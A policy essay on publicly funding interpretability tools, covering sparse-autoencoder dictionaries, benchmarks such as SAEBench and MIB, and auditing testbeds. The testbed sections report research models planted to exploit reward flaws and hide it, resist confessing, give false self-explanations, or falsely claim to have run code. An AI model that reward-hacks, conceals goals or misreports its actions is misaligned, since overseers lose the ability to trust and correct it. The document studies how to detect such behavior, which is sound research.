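XAI offers an encouraging precedent. Kitware built the first version of that program's toolkit in a year, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later paid for more work on it. GovSignals lists that office among the 13 government sponsors of AI Forge, so it could also support an interpretability tool long term. A year is enough to build a useful library or a modest testbed, particularly for a group that already has a prototype. If the group then loses interest, the open license lets anyone else take over the code.

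But Kitware is a software company with permanent engineers, and it could draw on four years of research by other teams. A university group may spend the first months of its award hiring. If each full-time person costs $250,000 a year with overhead, the cap pays for six people. The lead researcher has to give the project only a fifth of their time. Universities may bring in an industry partner with Riverside's approval, which would help, but national laboratories cannot take part. An FRO could join as a subcontractor but not lead a project.

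The final demonstration could also lead teams to neglect documentation and ease of installation, because a striking example is more likely to impress the council after 12 months. The published process ends with the demonstration and includes no money for maintenance. A team can apply again, but the council might prefer a new idea to another year of upkeep, and the challenge that justified the tool may be gone by then. For example, a team that built software for automated explanations in the first round would have to reframe it as a tool for predicting or diagnosing failures.

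An advantage of the changing agenda is that one-year projects limit how much money the government can lose when progress in AI overtakes a project, as Joshua Elliott found it could at DARPA. One-year projects seem well suited to building prototypes and finding out which tools deserve more investment, but a tool that other researchers come to depend on would need a second source of funding almost immediately.

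### What national-security sponsorship does to a shared tool

Military and intelligence agencies are natural customers for interpretability because they buy models they did not train and may rely on them in dangerous situations. They also have money to maintain what they use. Tools developed for the military can also benefit civilians, as the internet has.

The agenda matters more for some tools than for others. A library that reads a model's activations works the same way for a military analyst as for a medical researcher, but a benchmark's designers have to decide which failures count. They might test whether a model hides sabotage in a military plan but not whether it flatters a lonely user. In Marge's plan the agencies also contribute "operationally-relevant data", some of which may be too sensitive to publish. Outsiders could then download the software but not rerun the test meant to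 show that it works.

AI Forge is fairly open for now. DARPA asked universities in June whether they could support classified research, but the first call requires fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish. Later rounds could have different rules. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), which relies on a Wall Street Journal report, says the order moved CAISI's evaluations into a classified process. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites the same report. If the report is right, CAISI, one of AI Forge's three main partners, lost the freedom to publish its own tests in the month the program launched. An open license protects code that a university has already released, but it doesn't require an agency to publish what it found with that code.

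Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Others can work on one, even as technical lead, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit a written justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch. US computer science departments rely heavily on foreign students and postdocs, so these rules will probably exclude some of the best leaders and add paperwork for many teams. The rules do little to keep the results from foreign rivals, who can download any tool released under the Apache license, although defense agencies' worry about espionage is understandable.

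The greater harm may come later, because shared software can depend heavily on outside contributors, as Lean does. The published rules cover members of a project's team but do not address volunteers who submit improvements. A cautious university might decline such help from abroad during the award, and would then finish the year with fewer people who know the code well enough to maintain it.

The companies also have a conflict of interest, because they would be advising on how outsiders inspect their products. DARPA tells them that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, and it plans to let their representatives see what universities submitted in response to its June request. The companies know the technology best, and a tool they refuse to support may never reach a frontier model, so there is reason to involve them. Since the government controls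 the council, it could limit the conflict by publishing which companies advised on each project and what access they gave the winning team.

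## Would open feature dictionaries suit a fixed-term project?

A feature dictionary seems easy to commission from a temporary team. Making one is mostly engineering, and the work ends with files that anyone can count and download and many researchers can use. The main expense is computing, which AI Forge would cover on top of its cap on each award. It is less clear how long a dictionary stays useful, and whether the usual quality scores measure its usefulness at all.

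### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

Most current dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe the version that Google DeepMind uses. An encoder takes an activation *x*, which is a list of numbers from one place in the model, and gives every dictionary entry a strength:

*f* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

Here *E* is a table of weights and *b* a list of constants. The function σ compares each result with a threshold for that entry. Results above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the rest become zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the strengths:

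*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, and these directions are the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of active entries multiplied by a penalty λ that the researchers choose.

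Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4.5), and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use (1, 0) at strength 3 and (0, 1) at strength 4.5. This rebuilds the activation exactly with two active entries, so with a penalty of λ per active entry, the loss is 2λ. It could also use (0.6, 0.8) alone at strength 5.4, which gives (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09, so the loss is 0.09 + λ. With λ = 1, the single entry has the lower loss, 1.09 against 2. With λ = 0.05, the pair has the lower loss, 0.10 against 0.14.

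The example also suggests a weakness, which is that the penalty gives training a reason to add entries for combinations of features. If (1, 0) stood for "red" and (0, 1) for "car", the third direction would roughly stand for red cars. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault called feature absorption. An entry for words that start with S might work for 95% of them and fail on the rest because more specific entries respond to those words instead. Someone who relied on the entry's label would not expect it to miss them.

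A sparse autoencoder describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model reached it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts the output of one processing step from its input. This makes it easier to trace how one feature activates another, as in the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Google DeepMind has also trained cross-layer transcoders, which cover a whole model at once and give more compact traces, but cost much more to train.

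### From activations to a published release

The first Gemma Scope, from 2024, covers three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The team chose to take activations at three places in every layer of the two smaller models, and at one place in three layers of the largest.

It then ran the models on a large amount of text and saved the activations. Saving them for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes of disk. The whole project needed about 20 pebibytes, some 200 times as much. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for up to 100 days is still usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model again. The dictionaries trained on these activations did worst on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

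Nobody knows the best size or sparsity for a dictionary in advance, so the team trained many. The main release has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million entries in total, or more than 2,000 dictionaries if each level of sparsity is counted separately. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Training a single dictionary could require reading more than a gibibyte of data per second, so the engineers built servers that let several training jobs share the same stream of data.

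The entries then need labels. In Google DeepMind's automatic test, a language model reads some passages that activate an entry and some that don't, and writes a description. It then uses the description to guess which of a new set of passages activate the entry. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2025 that the average score can mislead, because a dictionary could contain thousands of easily labeled entries for particular word pairs while a few unreadable entries accounted for most of what the dictionary captures.

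As the last step, Google published the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a permissive license. A separate website lets people browse the features.

Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists four dictionaries at each of three places in every layer of ten models, or roughly 4,500 without transcoders and other extras. Most people need far fewer. For work that doesn't trace whole circuits, Google's guide to one of the models, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends choosing from four layers, usually with 30 to 60 entries active at a time. Saving data from one place in four layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would have taken about 2% of the first project's storage. A useful release could therefore be far smaller than Google's.

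### Plenty of users, but several suppliers

The first Gemma Scope release found users. Google DeepMind reports that it helped researchers study hallucinations and secrets stored in a model. Much of the research that criticizes dictionaries also used it, which is a benefit of publishing, since shared files let people check each other's findings without first spending months on training. But many of these users study dictionaries rather than use them to learn about a model, so their number is not good evidence that dictionaries work.

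The job also seems to depend more on computing than on staff. The two Gemma Scope papers have ten and six authors, while a typical FRO has 10 to 30 full-time staff. Those authors could use Google's chips, storage and existing software, so an independent team would need more engineers. Even so, much of its budget would go to a cloud company, and setting up a non-profit is an indirect way to buy computing.

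A modest dictionary now takes fairly little compute to train. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on a single GPU, using 500 million tokens. At that rate, training one for each of the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model would take 13 days. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post by researchers in the training program MATS, announces dictionaries for every layer of three Gemma models. The researchers trained the dictionaries because they had computing time left over.

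Companies may keep making feature dictionaries without public money if the dictionaries help them improve their products. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides 544 dictionaries, in 14 groups, that cover every layer of seven models. The Qwen team presents them as tools for developing models. In one example, a model switched to Chinese while answering in English, and the team stopped this by suppressing a Chinese-language feature. The team also used features in training to reduce language mixing and endless repetition.

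This leaves a narrower gap for a fixed-term project to fill than the high cost of Gemma Scope suggests. The most obvious candidates are important open-weight models whose developers don't publish dictionaries, and large models that a small team can't afford to cover.

### SAEBench and the trouble with scores

A funder also needs to know whether it has received a good dictionary. Until recently, most researchers judged a new design by how accurately it rebuilt activations with a given number of active entries. For SAEBench, an attempt at a better evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, mostly on activations from one layer of a small Gemma or Pythia model, and scored them on eight measures. One measure tests whether a single entry can identify a known concept, such as a profession. Another tests whether changing a few entries can switch the model's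 answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

Dictionaries that reconstructed activations better did not reliably do better on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns broad and specific concepts at the same time, was slightly worse at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but for most designs they separated concepts less well. A funder that paid for size and accuracy could therefore have ended up with a worse tool. Google later used Matryoshka training in Gemma Scope 2.

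Karvonen and colleagues worked on SAEBench through MATS, with a philanthropic grant and donated computing. SAEBench is shared infrastructure that needed neither an ARPA-style program nor an FRO.

Some of SAEBench's measures have since turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), who had also worked on SAEBench, checked six of them in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two measures of how well a dictionary separates concepts could give worse scores as training went on, and he recommends against using them. Matryoshka had done well on both, though it also led on three other measures.

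Chanin then trained four slightly different versions of a Matryoshka dictionary three times each, changing only the random starting point between repeats. On nine of the scores, a different version came out best in each repeat. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. So most of the scores stable enough to write into a contract are ones that Karvonen and colleagues found to be a poor guide to everything else. One exception is a newer test that uses 113 datasets instead of 5, so more careful benchmarks could help.

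Korznikov and colleagues raise a more basic doubt. They invented 3,200 features, mixed them into artificial activations of 100 numbers each, and tested whether four sparse autoencoder designs could recover them. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, each design accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the designs, including the one Gemma Scope used, recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%.

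Almost all the recovered features were common ones. If the same is true in real models, dictionaries may miss the rare features that safety researchers want, such as one for deceiving an evaluator. But nobody knows how closely the artificial activations resemble real ones.

In a second test, the team trained dictionaries on real models while keeping part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe their entries, and 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. The result doesn't show that ordinary dictionaries are random, because training could still adjust the rest of each autoencoder.

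Dictionaries can also score well after little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one design identified concepts with an accuracy of 0.719 after training on 5 million tokens and 0.735 after 500 million. Perhaps future projects can skip most of the training. But the paper warns that dictionaries that behave alike need not contain the same features, so the extra training may improve something the scores don't measure. These dictionaries also used well over a thousand entries at a time, far more than usual.

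### Dictionaries against simple probes

Google DeepMind's own comparison was the most damaging result for dictionaries. Smith and colleagues tested how well dictionary entries could detect harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a trick to get around a model's safeguards. They compared the entries with a linear probe trained on labeled harmful and harmless prompts.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, and the main test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with different jailbreaks. The team expected a dictionary to do well on this test because a rule that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training set.

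The linear probe's ROC-AUC was above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 would be perfect. A single dictionary entry could not fit the training set. A combination of about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Retraining the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

When the team trained a linear probe on activations reconstructed by a Gemma Scope dictionary, performance fell by 0.048 on the new prompts but by only 0.002 on prompts similar to the training set. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that mattered little for reconstruction but a lot for recognizing an unfamiliar kind of harmful prompt.

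This was one task on one model, and harmful intent may be too vague a concept to match a few features. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* after testing many datasets. Dictionaries sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the two lead researchers recall repeatedly finding promising results for dictionaries that vanished once they looked harder for a strong alternative. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both comparisons, so the two are not fully independent. But they had also worked on Gemma Scope, so they had no obvious motive to make dictionaries look bad.

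Google DeepMind's interpretability team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It still published Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, hoping others would find it useful. An FRO with five years of funding and a mission to build dictionaries would have found it much harder to change course.

Defenders reply that these were the wrong tests. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Unlike a dictionary, a linear probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. For example, in the same Google DeepMind project, one of the dictionary entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe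 that ultimately performed best.

This is a good argument, but discovery needs fair comparisons too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the text that most strongly activated a linear probe. AuditBench is closer to what Peng and colleagues have in mind, since its AI agent has to find a planted behavior without knowing what it is. Sparse autoencoders added little in that test.

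Researchers also disagree about how to read the positive results on classification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey published in October, notes that the studies differ in which activations they use, how they combine them across a text, and what they compare dictionaries with. Positive and negative results can therefore both be correct, and a funder can infer little from success on one task about how well dictionaries will do on the next.

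Newer designs may do better. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), making the encoder respond more to an activation's direction than to its size raised single-entry classification accuracy from 0.667 to 0.808, with no change in reconstruction. The improvement was uneven across tasks, and the baseline was a standard dictionary, not the best available probe. But a gain this large suggests that at least some of the weakness comes from how people have trained dictionaries so far.

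A different kind of tool may also replace feature dictionaries. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that turns activations directly into readable text. The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), reports that AI agents using the method beat the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Anthropic released the training code and trained versions for popular open models. But a month later, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders, which learn feature dictionaries, as a valuable tool and presented a new variant.

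### How fast a dictionary ages

A dictionary's directions refer to one layer of one model. When Google replaced Gemma 2 with Gemma 3, the old dictionaries still described Gemma 2 correctly, but fewer people had reason to study it. Dictionaries for Gemma 3 came out about nine months after the model. A project that takes two years to finish its dictionaries might describe a model that most researchers no longer study.

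Dictionaries still work after smaller changes to a model. Lieberum and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on a base model worked almost as well on its chat version as those made for that version. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports the same for a language model that writes by filling in masked words, except at its deepest layer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested Google's dictionaries on models made smaller by removing weights. When a small Gemma 3 model lost half its weights, the share of variation that the dictionary failed to explain rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with a careful removal method, and to 7.7% with a cruder one.

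All of these tests mainly measure reconstruction, so they could overstate how well a dictionary carries over. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that chat training mostly changes how strongly a model uses its old features, but also adds a few new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word. Those few could be the features an auditor is looking for. Smith and colleagues' improvement from retraining on chat data fits this suspicion.

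Different models may eventually be able to share one dictionary. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives each model a small translator that converts its activations into a common format. The paper trained a single dictionary of 32,768 entries on translated activations from four models, then connected a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining the dictionary. The dictionary left 13–15% of the variation in translated activations unexplained for the original four models and about 11% for OLMo. These figures exclude whatever the translator lost, although the paper reports only a modest loss when the rebuilt activations were tested inside the models.

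If this method also works for much larger and newer models, a dictionary could stay useful for years. But a shared dictionary might capture only what models have in common, and so miss what is new about the latest one.

Techniques become outdated, just as models do. A dictionary from 2024 lacks the Matryoshka training used in Gemma Scope 2 and the new encoder from *Size Doesn't Matter*. Even if everyone kept studying Gemma 2, they would probably want to retrain its dictionaries.

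### One dictionary, or a way of making them

A funder could pay for a fixed dictionary of a chosen model, or for a process that produces a dictionary for each new model. The process would include software, settings that work without much adjustment, automatic labeling, and a test of whether the results are useful.

A fixed dictionary makes sense if many researchers will keep studying the same model for years, as biologists do with the fruit fly. The best evidence would be a steady flow of papers on that model after its successor appears. The funder should also check that a small trial dictionary helps people discover something that simpler methods miss, and that the model's developer has no plans to publish a dictionary. Even then, the work needs a grant of computing time and a few engineers for perhaps a year. That is too small a project for an FRO, and it would give a program manager little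 to do.

The case for funding a process depends on whether it works on models its builders have never seen. The evidence for the training part is encouraging. Google DeepMind used the same learning rate and batch size for Gemma Scope 2 as for the first release, and saved work by adapting the base models' dictionaries for the chat models. The Qwen team used a single pipeline for models of two quite different designs.

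But these releases show only that a process can reliably produce dictionaries, not that the dictionaries are useful. A convincing trial would set the whole process in advance, apply it to several newly released models in turn, and give the results to people or AI agents searching for unknown problems. The process would deserve large-scale funding if it took weeks rather than months per model and the dictionaries regularly outperformed linear probes, plain conversation with the model, and newer tools such as Anthropic's.

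No such result exists yet. Until one does, it makes sense to fund the trial itself, which could run on small open-weight models and would fit an ARPA-style program better than an FRO. A program manager could pay one team to improve dictionaries, another to develop a rival method and a third to test both, then move money away from whichever method fell behind. An FRO would become more attractive once the method was stable. It could finish the software and hand it to the developers of open-weight models, who could then routinely make a dictionary for each release.

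## Would testbeds with known answers suit a milestone-driven program?

A trial that compares feature dictionaries with rival methods needs a way to tell which method was right. For most models this is impossible because nobody knows the true explanation of what the model did. Researchers therefore build testbeds whose correct explanations they know in advance. An ARPA-style program could fund a team to build a testbed, and could also use one to decide which projects continue.

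### No answer key

Suppose a model refuses a request, and one tool attributes the refusal to a feature for weapons while another attributes it to a feature for legal risk. Both explanations sound plausible, and a feature can be active without affecting the output.

Sharkey and colleagues describe several ways to test an explanation when the correct one isn't known. A researcher can use the explanation to predict or edit the model's behavior, or replace part of the network with a handmade substitute. All of these tests take a lot of work and can mislead. For example, a circuit (the part of a network that supposedly performs a task) can match the whole model well on average but badly on individual examples.

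Researchers also tend to compare interpretability methods only with each other. Martian, an interpretability company that offers a $1 million prize for progress in the field, calls this "grading on a curve". A new method can outperform weak alternatives and still do worse than a well-chosen prompt.

### Programs written into a network

The surest way to know what a network computes is to design its parameters. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that translates a short, readable program into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

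One of their programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, and a later layer averages the marks up to that point. Each activation has 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A tool that reports any other intermediate step is wrong.

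Lindner and colleagues concede that these networks are not necessarily realistic. The compiler gives every variable its own direction, so the networks have no superposition, the problem that feature dictionaries are supposed to solve. The team partly fixed this by training compressed versions with fewer numbers per activation. These versions dropped the unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. The programs are still tiny, so a tool that works on them may not work on anything larger, though one that fails probably has a serious flaw.

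Trainers can also force a network to follow a chosen design while it learns its parameters in the usual way. They replace some of its activations with those from another input and penalize the network unless its output changes as the design predicts. This produces a trained network with a known circuit, but so far only for simple tasks.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), combines one network of this kind with four ordinary language models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. Its four tasks are arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions, school science questions, and a task about names. In the names task, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone an apple, and the model has to name the recipient, "Mary".

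MIB has two tracks. The first scores methods for finding circuits. The evaluators let the proposed circuit run normally and replace the activations in the rest of the network with those from an altered input that has a different answer. If the circuit really does the work, the model should still prefer the original answer. The score is called faithfulness:

*f* = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

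Here *m* measures how strongly the model prefers the original answer when only the circuit runs normally (*C*), when the whole network does (*N*), and when nothing does (∅). If these preferences are 2, 4 and −4, the faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A large circuit can score well just by including most of the network, so MIB repeats the test at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One of its two summary scores is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and a perfect faithfulness of 1, so lower is better.

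On the task about names in GPT-2, a small and much-studied model, randomly chosen circuits scored 0.75 and the best methods scored 0.02 or 0.03. One of the best methods measures each connection's effect exactly by replacing the connections one at a time. Faster methods estimate the same effects from gradients, which describe how sensitive the output is to small changes.

The methods placed in a quite different order on the network with a known circuit, where Mueller and colleagues could check directly whether a method ranked the true connections above the others. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The exact method, which had done best on GPT-2, scored 0.28. The method with the best results across MIB scored 0.71, and a simpler version scored 0.78. The exact method is slow, so the team ran it on fewer examples, which may have lowered its score. One small network is also weak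 evidence about any method. But the result is a warning that high faithfulness doesn't guarantee a method has found the right circuit.

The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the correct answer in a list. Researchers change the variable inside the model and check whether the output changes as predicted. On the science questions, a method trained specifically to find this position variable in Gemma 2 averaged 76% accuracy. Choosing among ordinary neurons averaged 63%, and choosing among sparse autoencoder features averaged 54%.

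This track depends on a guess about how the model works. For addition, Mueller and colleagues assumed that models carry the one, as schoolchildren do. The methods did no better than chance on Gemma 2 and showed only faint signs of success on Llama 3.1. The methods may have failed, or these models may add in some other way. A program manager could not tell from the scores alone whether to cut the teams' funding or correct the test.

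MIB does make teams easy to compare. It has public leaderboards and a private test set, which in one task uses names that do not appear in the public data. It was also the basis for a 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked particularly well for finding circuits, and that methods that can capture non-linear patterns substantially improved the search for variables. An ARPA-style program gives several teams the same problem to encourage this kind of progress.

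### Blind auditors and planted behaviors

Other testbeds use language models with a planted behavior, often called model organisms. The builders know which behavior they planted, but usually not how the model computes it, so an auditor can pass the test without explaining any of the model's internal computations.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. It then asked four teams to find the problem without telling them what it was. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded and that sparse autoencoders were among the techniques the teams used. One model is too few to estimate how often such audits work, and people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

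AuditBench avoids the second problem by using an AI agent as the auditor. Its results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. Some models had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The best tool uses a second AI to write many openings for the model to continue. It found the behavior more than 80% of the time in the models trained on documents, but helped much less with the others.

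The five tools that read or alter a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group of models. In the groups with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders did help in one case, where the agent found a model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But two tools that only prompt the model succeeded in 15 of 16.

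Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the agent didn't use it. For a model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder highlighted features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A score on AuditBench therefore measures the tool and the agent together. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger agent might benefit more from the same tools.

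In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) examined when it is enough to ask a model to explain itself. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a confident but false one. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

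When the models' explanations of their own behavior were correct, asking for them worked at least as well as any interpretability tool. Otherwise, gradient-based tools improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. An automated search through 78 further experiments found little improvement on the gradient methods. Interpretability tools thus seem most worthwhile when a model's own explanation is missing or false, but even then the measured benefit is small.

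### Forty successes in fifty

Suppose that a program requires each team to name the planted behavior in 80% of 50 unseen models, and that one team gets exactly 40 right. The evaluators could have built 50 other models, and the team might then have scored 36 or 44. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, estimates the team's underlying success rate:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

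With *p* = 0.8, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the team may be well below or well above the target.

The same problem is visible from the other side, in the chance that a team with a given underlying success rate gets at least 40 right:

| Underlying success rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 70% | 8% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 80% | 58% |
| 85% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

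The exam reliably separates a team with an underlying rate of 70% from one at 90%, but a team whose rate exactly meets the target would lose its funding 42% of the time. Requiring the whole interval to lie above 80% isn't a good solution, because a team would need 46 correct answers, and one with an underlying rate of 90% would get that many only 43% of the time.

A better rule would let the manager end a project that scores 34 or fewer, since the whole interval is then below 80%, continue one that scores 46 or more, and order a second batch of models if the score falls in between. With 400 models and the same 80% score, the interval would shrink to 76–84%.

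This arithmetic assumes that the models are independent, but they may not be. AuditBench has four models for each behavior in its main set, and a tool that finds a behavior in one may well find it in the other three. In the extreme case, 50 models with only ten behaviors would count as ten independent tests, and the interval for eight successes in ten is 49–94%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model, but repeated runs only show how reliably it handles those models. A program that wants to know how well a tool works on new behaviors needs more behaviors in its testbed.

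The wording of the milestone matters too. On AuditBench, one correct guess in ten counts as a success. All of its test models have a planted behavior, so the benchmark doesn't penalize an agent for flagging models without one. A program should set the number of guesses in advance and include some models with no planted behavior.

Even a true success rate of 80% would not show that interpretability had helped, because ordinary questioning might have done as well. The evaluators would have to try both on the same models. If the tool found 40 behaviors across 50 models and questioning found 35, ten might be found only by the tool and five only by questioning. A split at least that uneven would happen about 30% of the time even if the two methods were equally good. Showing a modest advantage over questioning therefore takes far more than 50 models.

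### Planted and natural behaviors

A test based on planted behaviors is useful only if success on it carries over to behaviors that nobody planted. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that even the method of planting a behavior matters a great deal. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as preferring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

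One of the tools they tested was the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% in models that learned it by imitating another model's answers. Models whose habit came from a more realistic version of ordinary training were also often harder to interpret. The ranking of training methods varied by habit and tool, so an evaluator can't correct for the training method by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

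Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to explain themselves. On average, these kept 85.7% of the original model's score for conversation and 46.7% of its score for natural-looking reasoning. The team retrained them with a gentler method. The logit lens, a tool that reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers, improved most in the models that regained the most general ability. This is a correlation, but it suggests that Pando's negative results for some tools may partly reflect damaged models.

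The most direct evidence on natural behaviors comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which an AI agent looked for odd behavior in ordinary responses and then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 misread the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Experiments like this supply known answers without researchers having to plant a behavior in the model, and a full investigation costs about $1–2.

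A second AI agent then read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit would change the model's behavior. Sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders all failed to improve its predictions. The result held for two main test models and for predictors from three companies. Another AI spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still didn't improve. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, so he had no obvious motive to make them look bad.

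Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behavior often leaves a concept in the model's activations that is unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In the natural cases, the cause was in the prompt. The tools usually revealed the cause and the behavior, but almost never the link between them.

That explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ because the agent had to predict the effect of an edit rather than discover an unknown behavior, and it could only read activations, not change them. Anyone with access to the model could also try the edit instead of predicting its effect. The result suggests that success in auditing games does not automatically carry over to other tasks, but it does not prove that the tools are useless.

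At least one auditing method has worked on both kinds of behavior. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on open examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up faster than one that does not. One Qwen model was known to claim, in rare cases, that it had run code when it had not. Training 5% of the parameters brought out this behavior 64% as strongly as training all of them. For two other behaviors, which an extensive search had not found in the model, the figure was zero.

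The method reveals nothing about a model's internal computations, and it works only if the auditor already suspects the right behavior. Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. But it is another baseline for interpretability tools to beat.

### Keeping the exam honest

Developers can also tune a tool to its test until a high score means little. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of their 56 models, covering 6 of the 14 behaviors. This is normal practice, but a program would have to keep such models out of its final test. Tuning is also becoming easier. The AI that spent a night adjusting tools for Karvonen and colleagues found nothing, but on an easier benchmark it might have found settings that worked only there.

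Sealed tests like TrojAI's help, but if evaluators always plant behaviors the same way, teams will learn to detect the method, even in new models. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models that were built in several ways, including some that learned from another model, and that show the planted behavior equally strongly. An evaluator could also keep one planting method secret until the final round.

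The evaluator has to check the models themselves as well. Kane and colleagues screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models and found that only seven clearly showed their stated behavior. If a program's exam had the same flaw, a team could fail for missing a behavior that was barely there. Wang and colleagues propose also comparing each model with the original for general knowledge, conversation and natural-looking output. If planting has done too much damage, the trainers can blend the two sets of parameters:

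*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*₀ + *qW*₁

*W*₀ stands for the original model's parameters and *W*₁ for those of the model with the planted behavior. At *q* = 0 the behavior is gone, and at *q* = 1 it is at full strength. The trainers look for a value in between that keeps the behavior and most of the model's abilities.

The final test should also include natural behaviors whose causes the evaluators have confirmed by experiment. These behaviors are less tidy than planted ones, but they are the best available check on whether a tool works outside the testbed.

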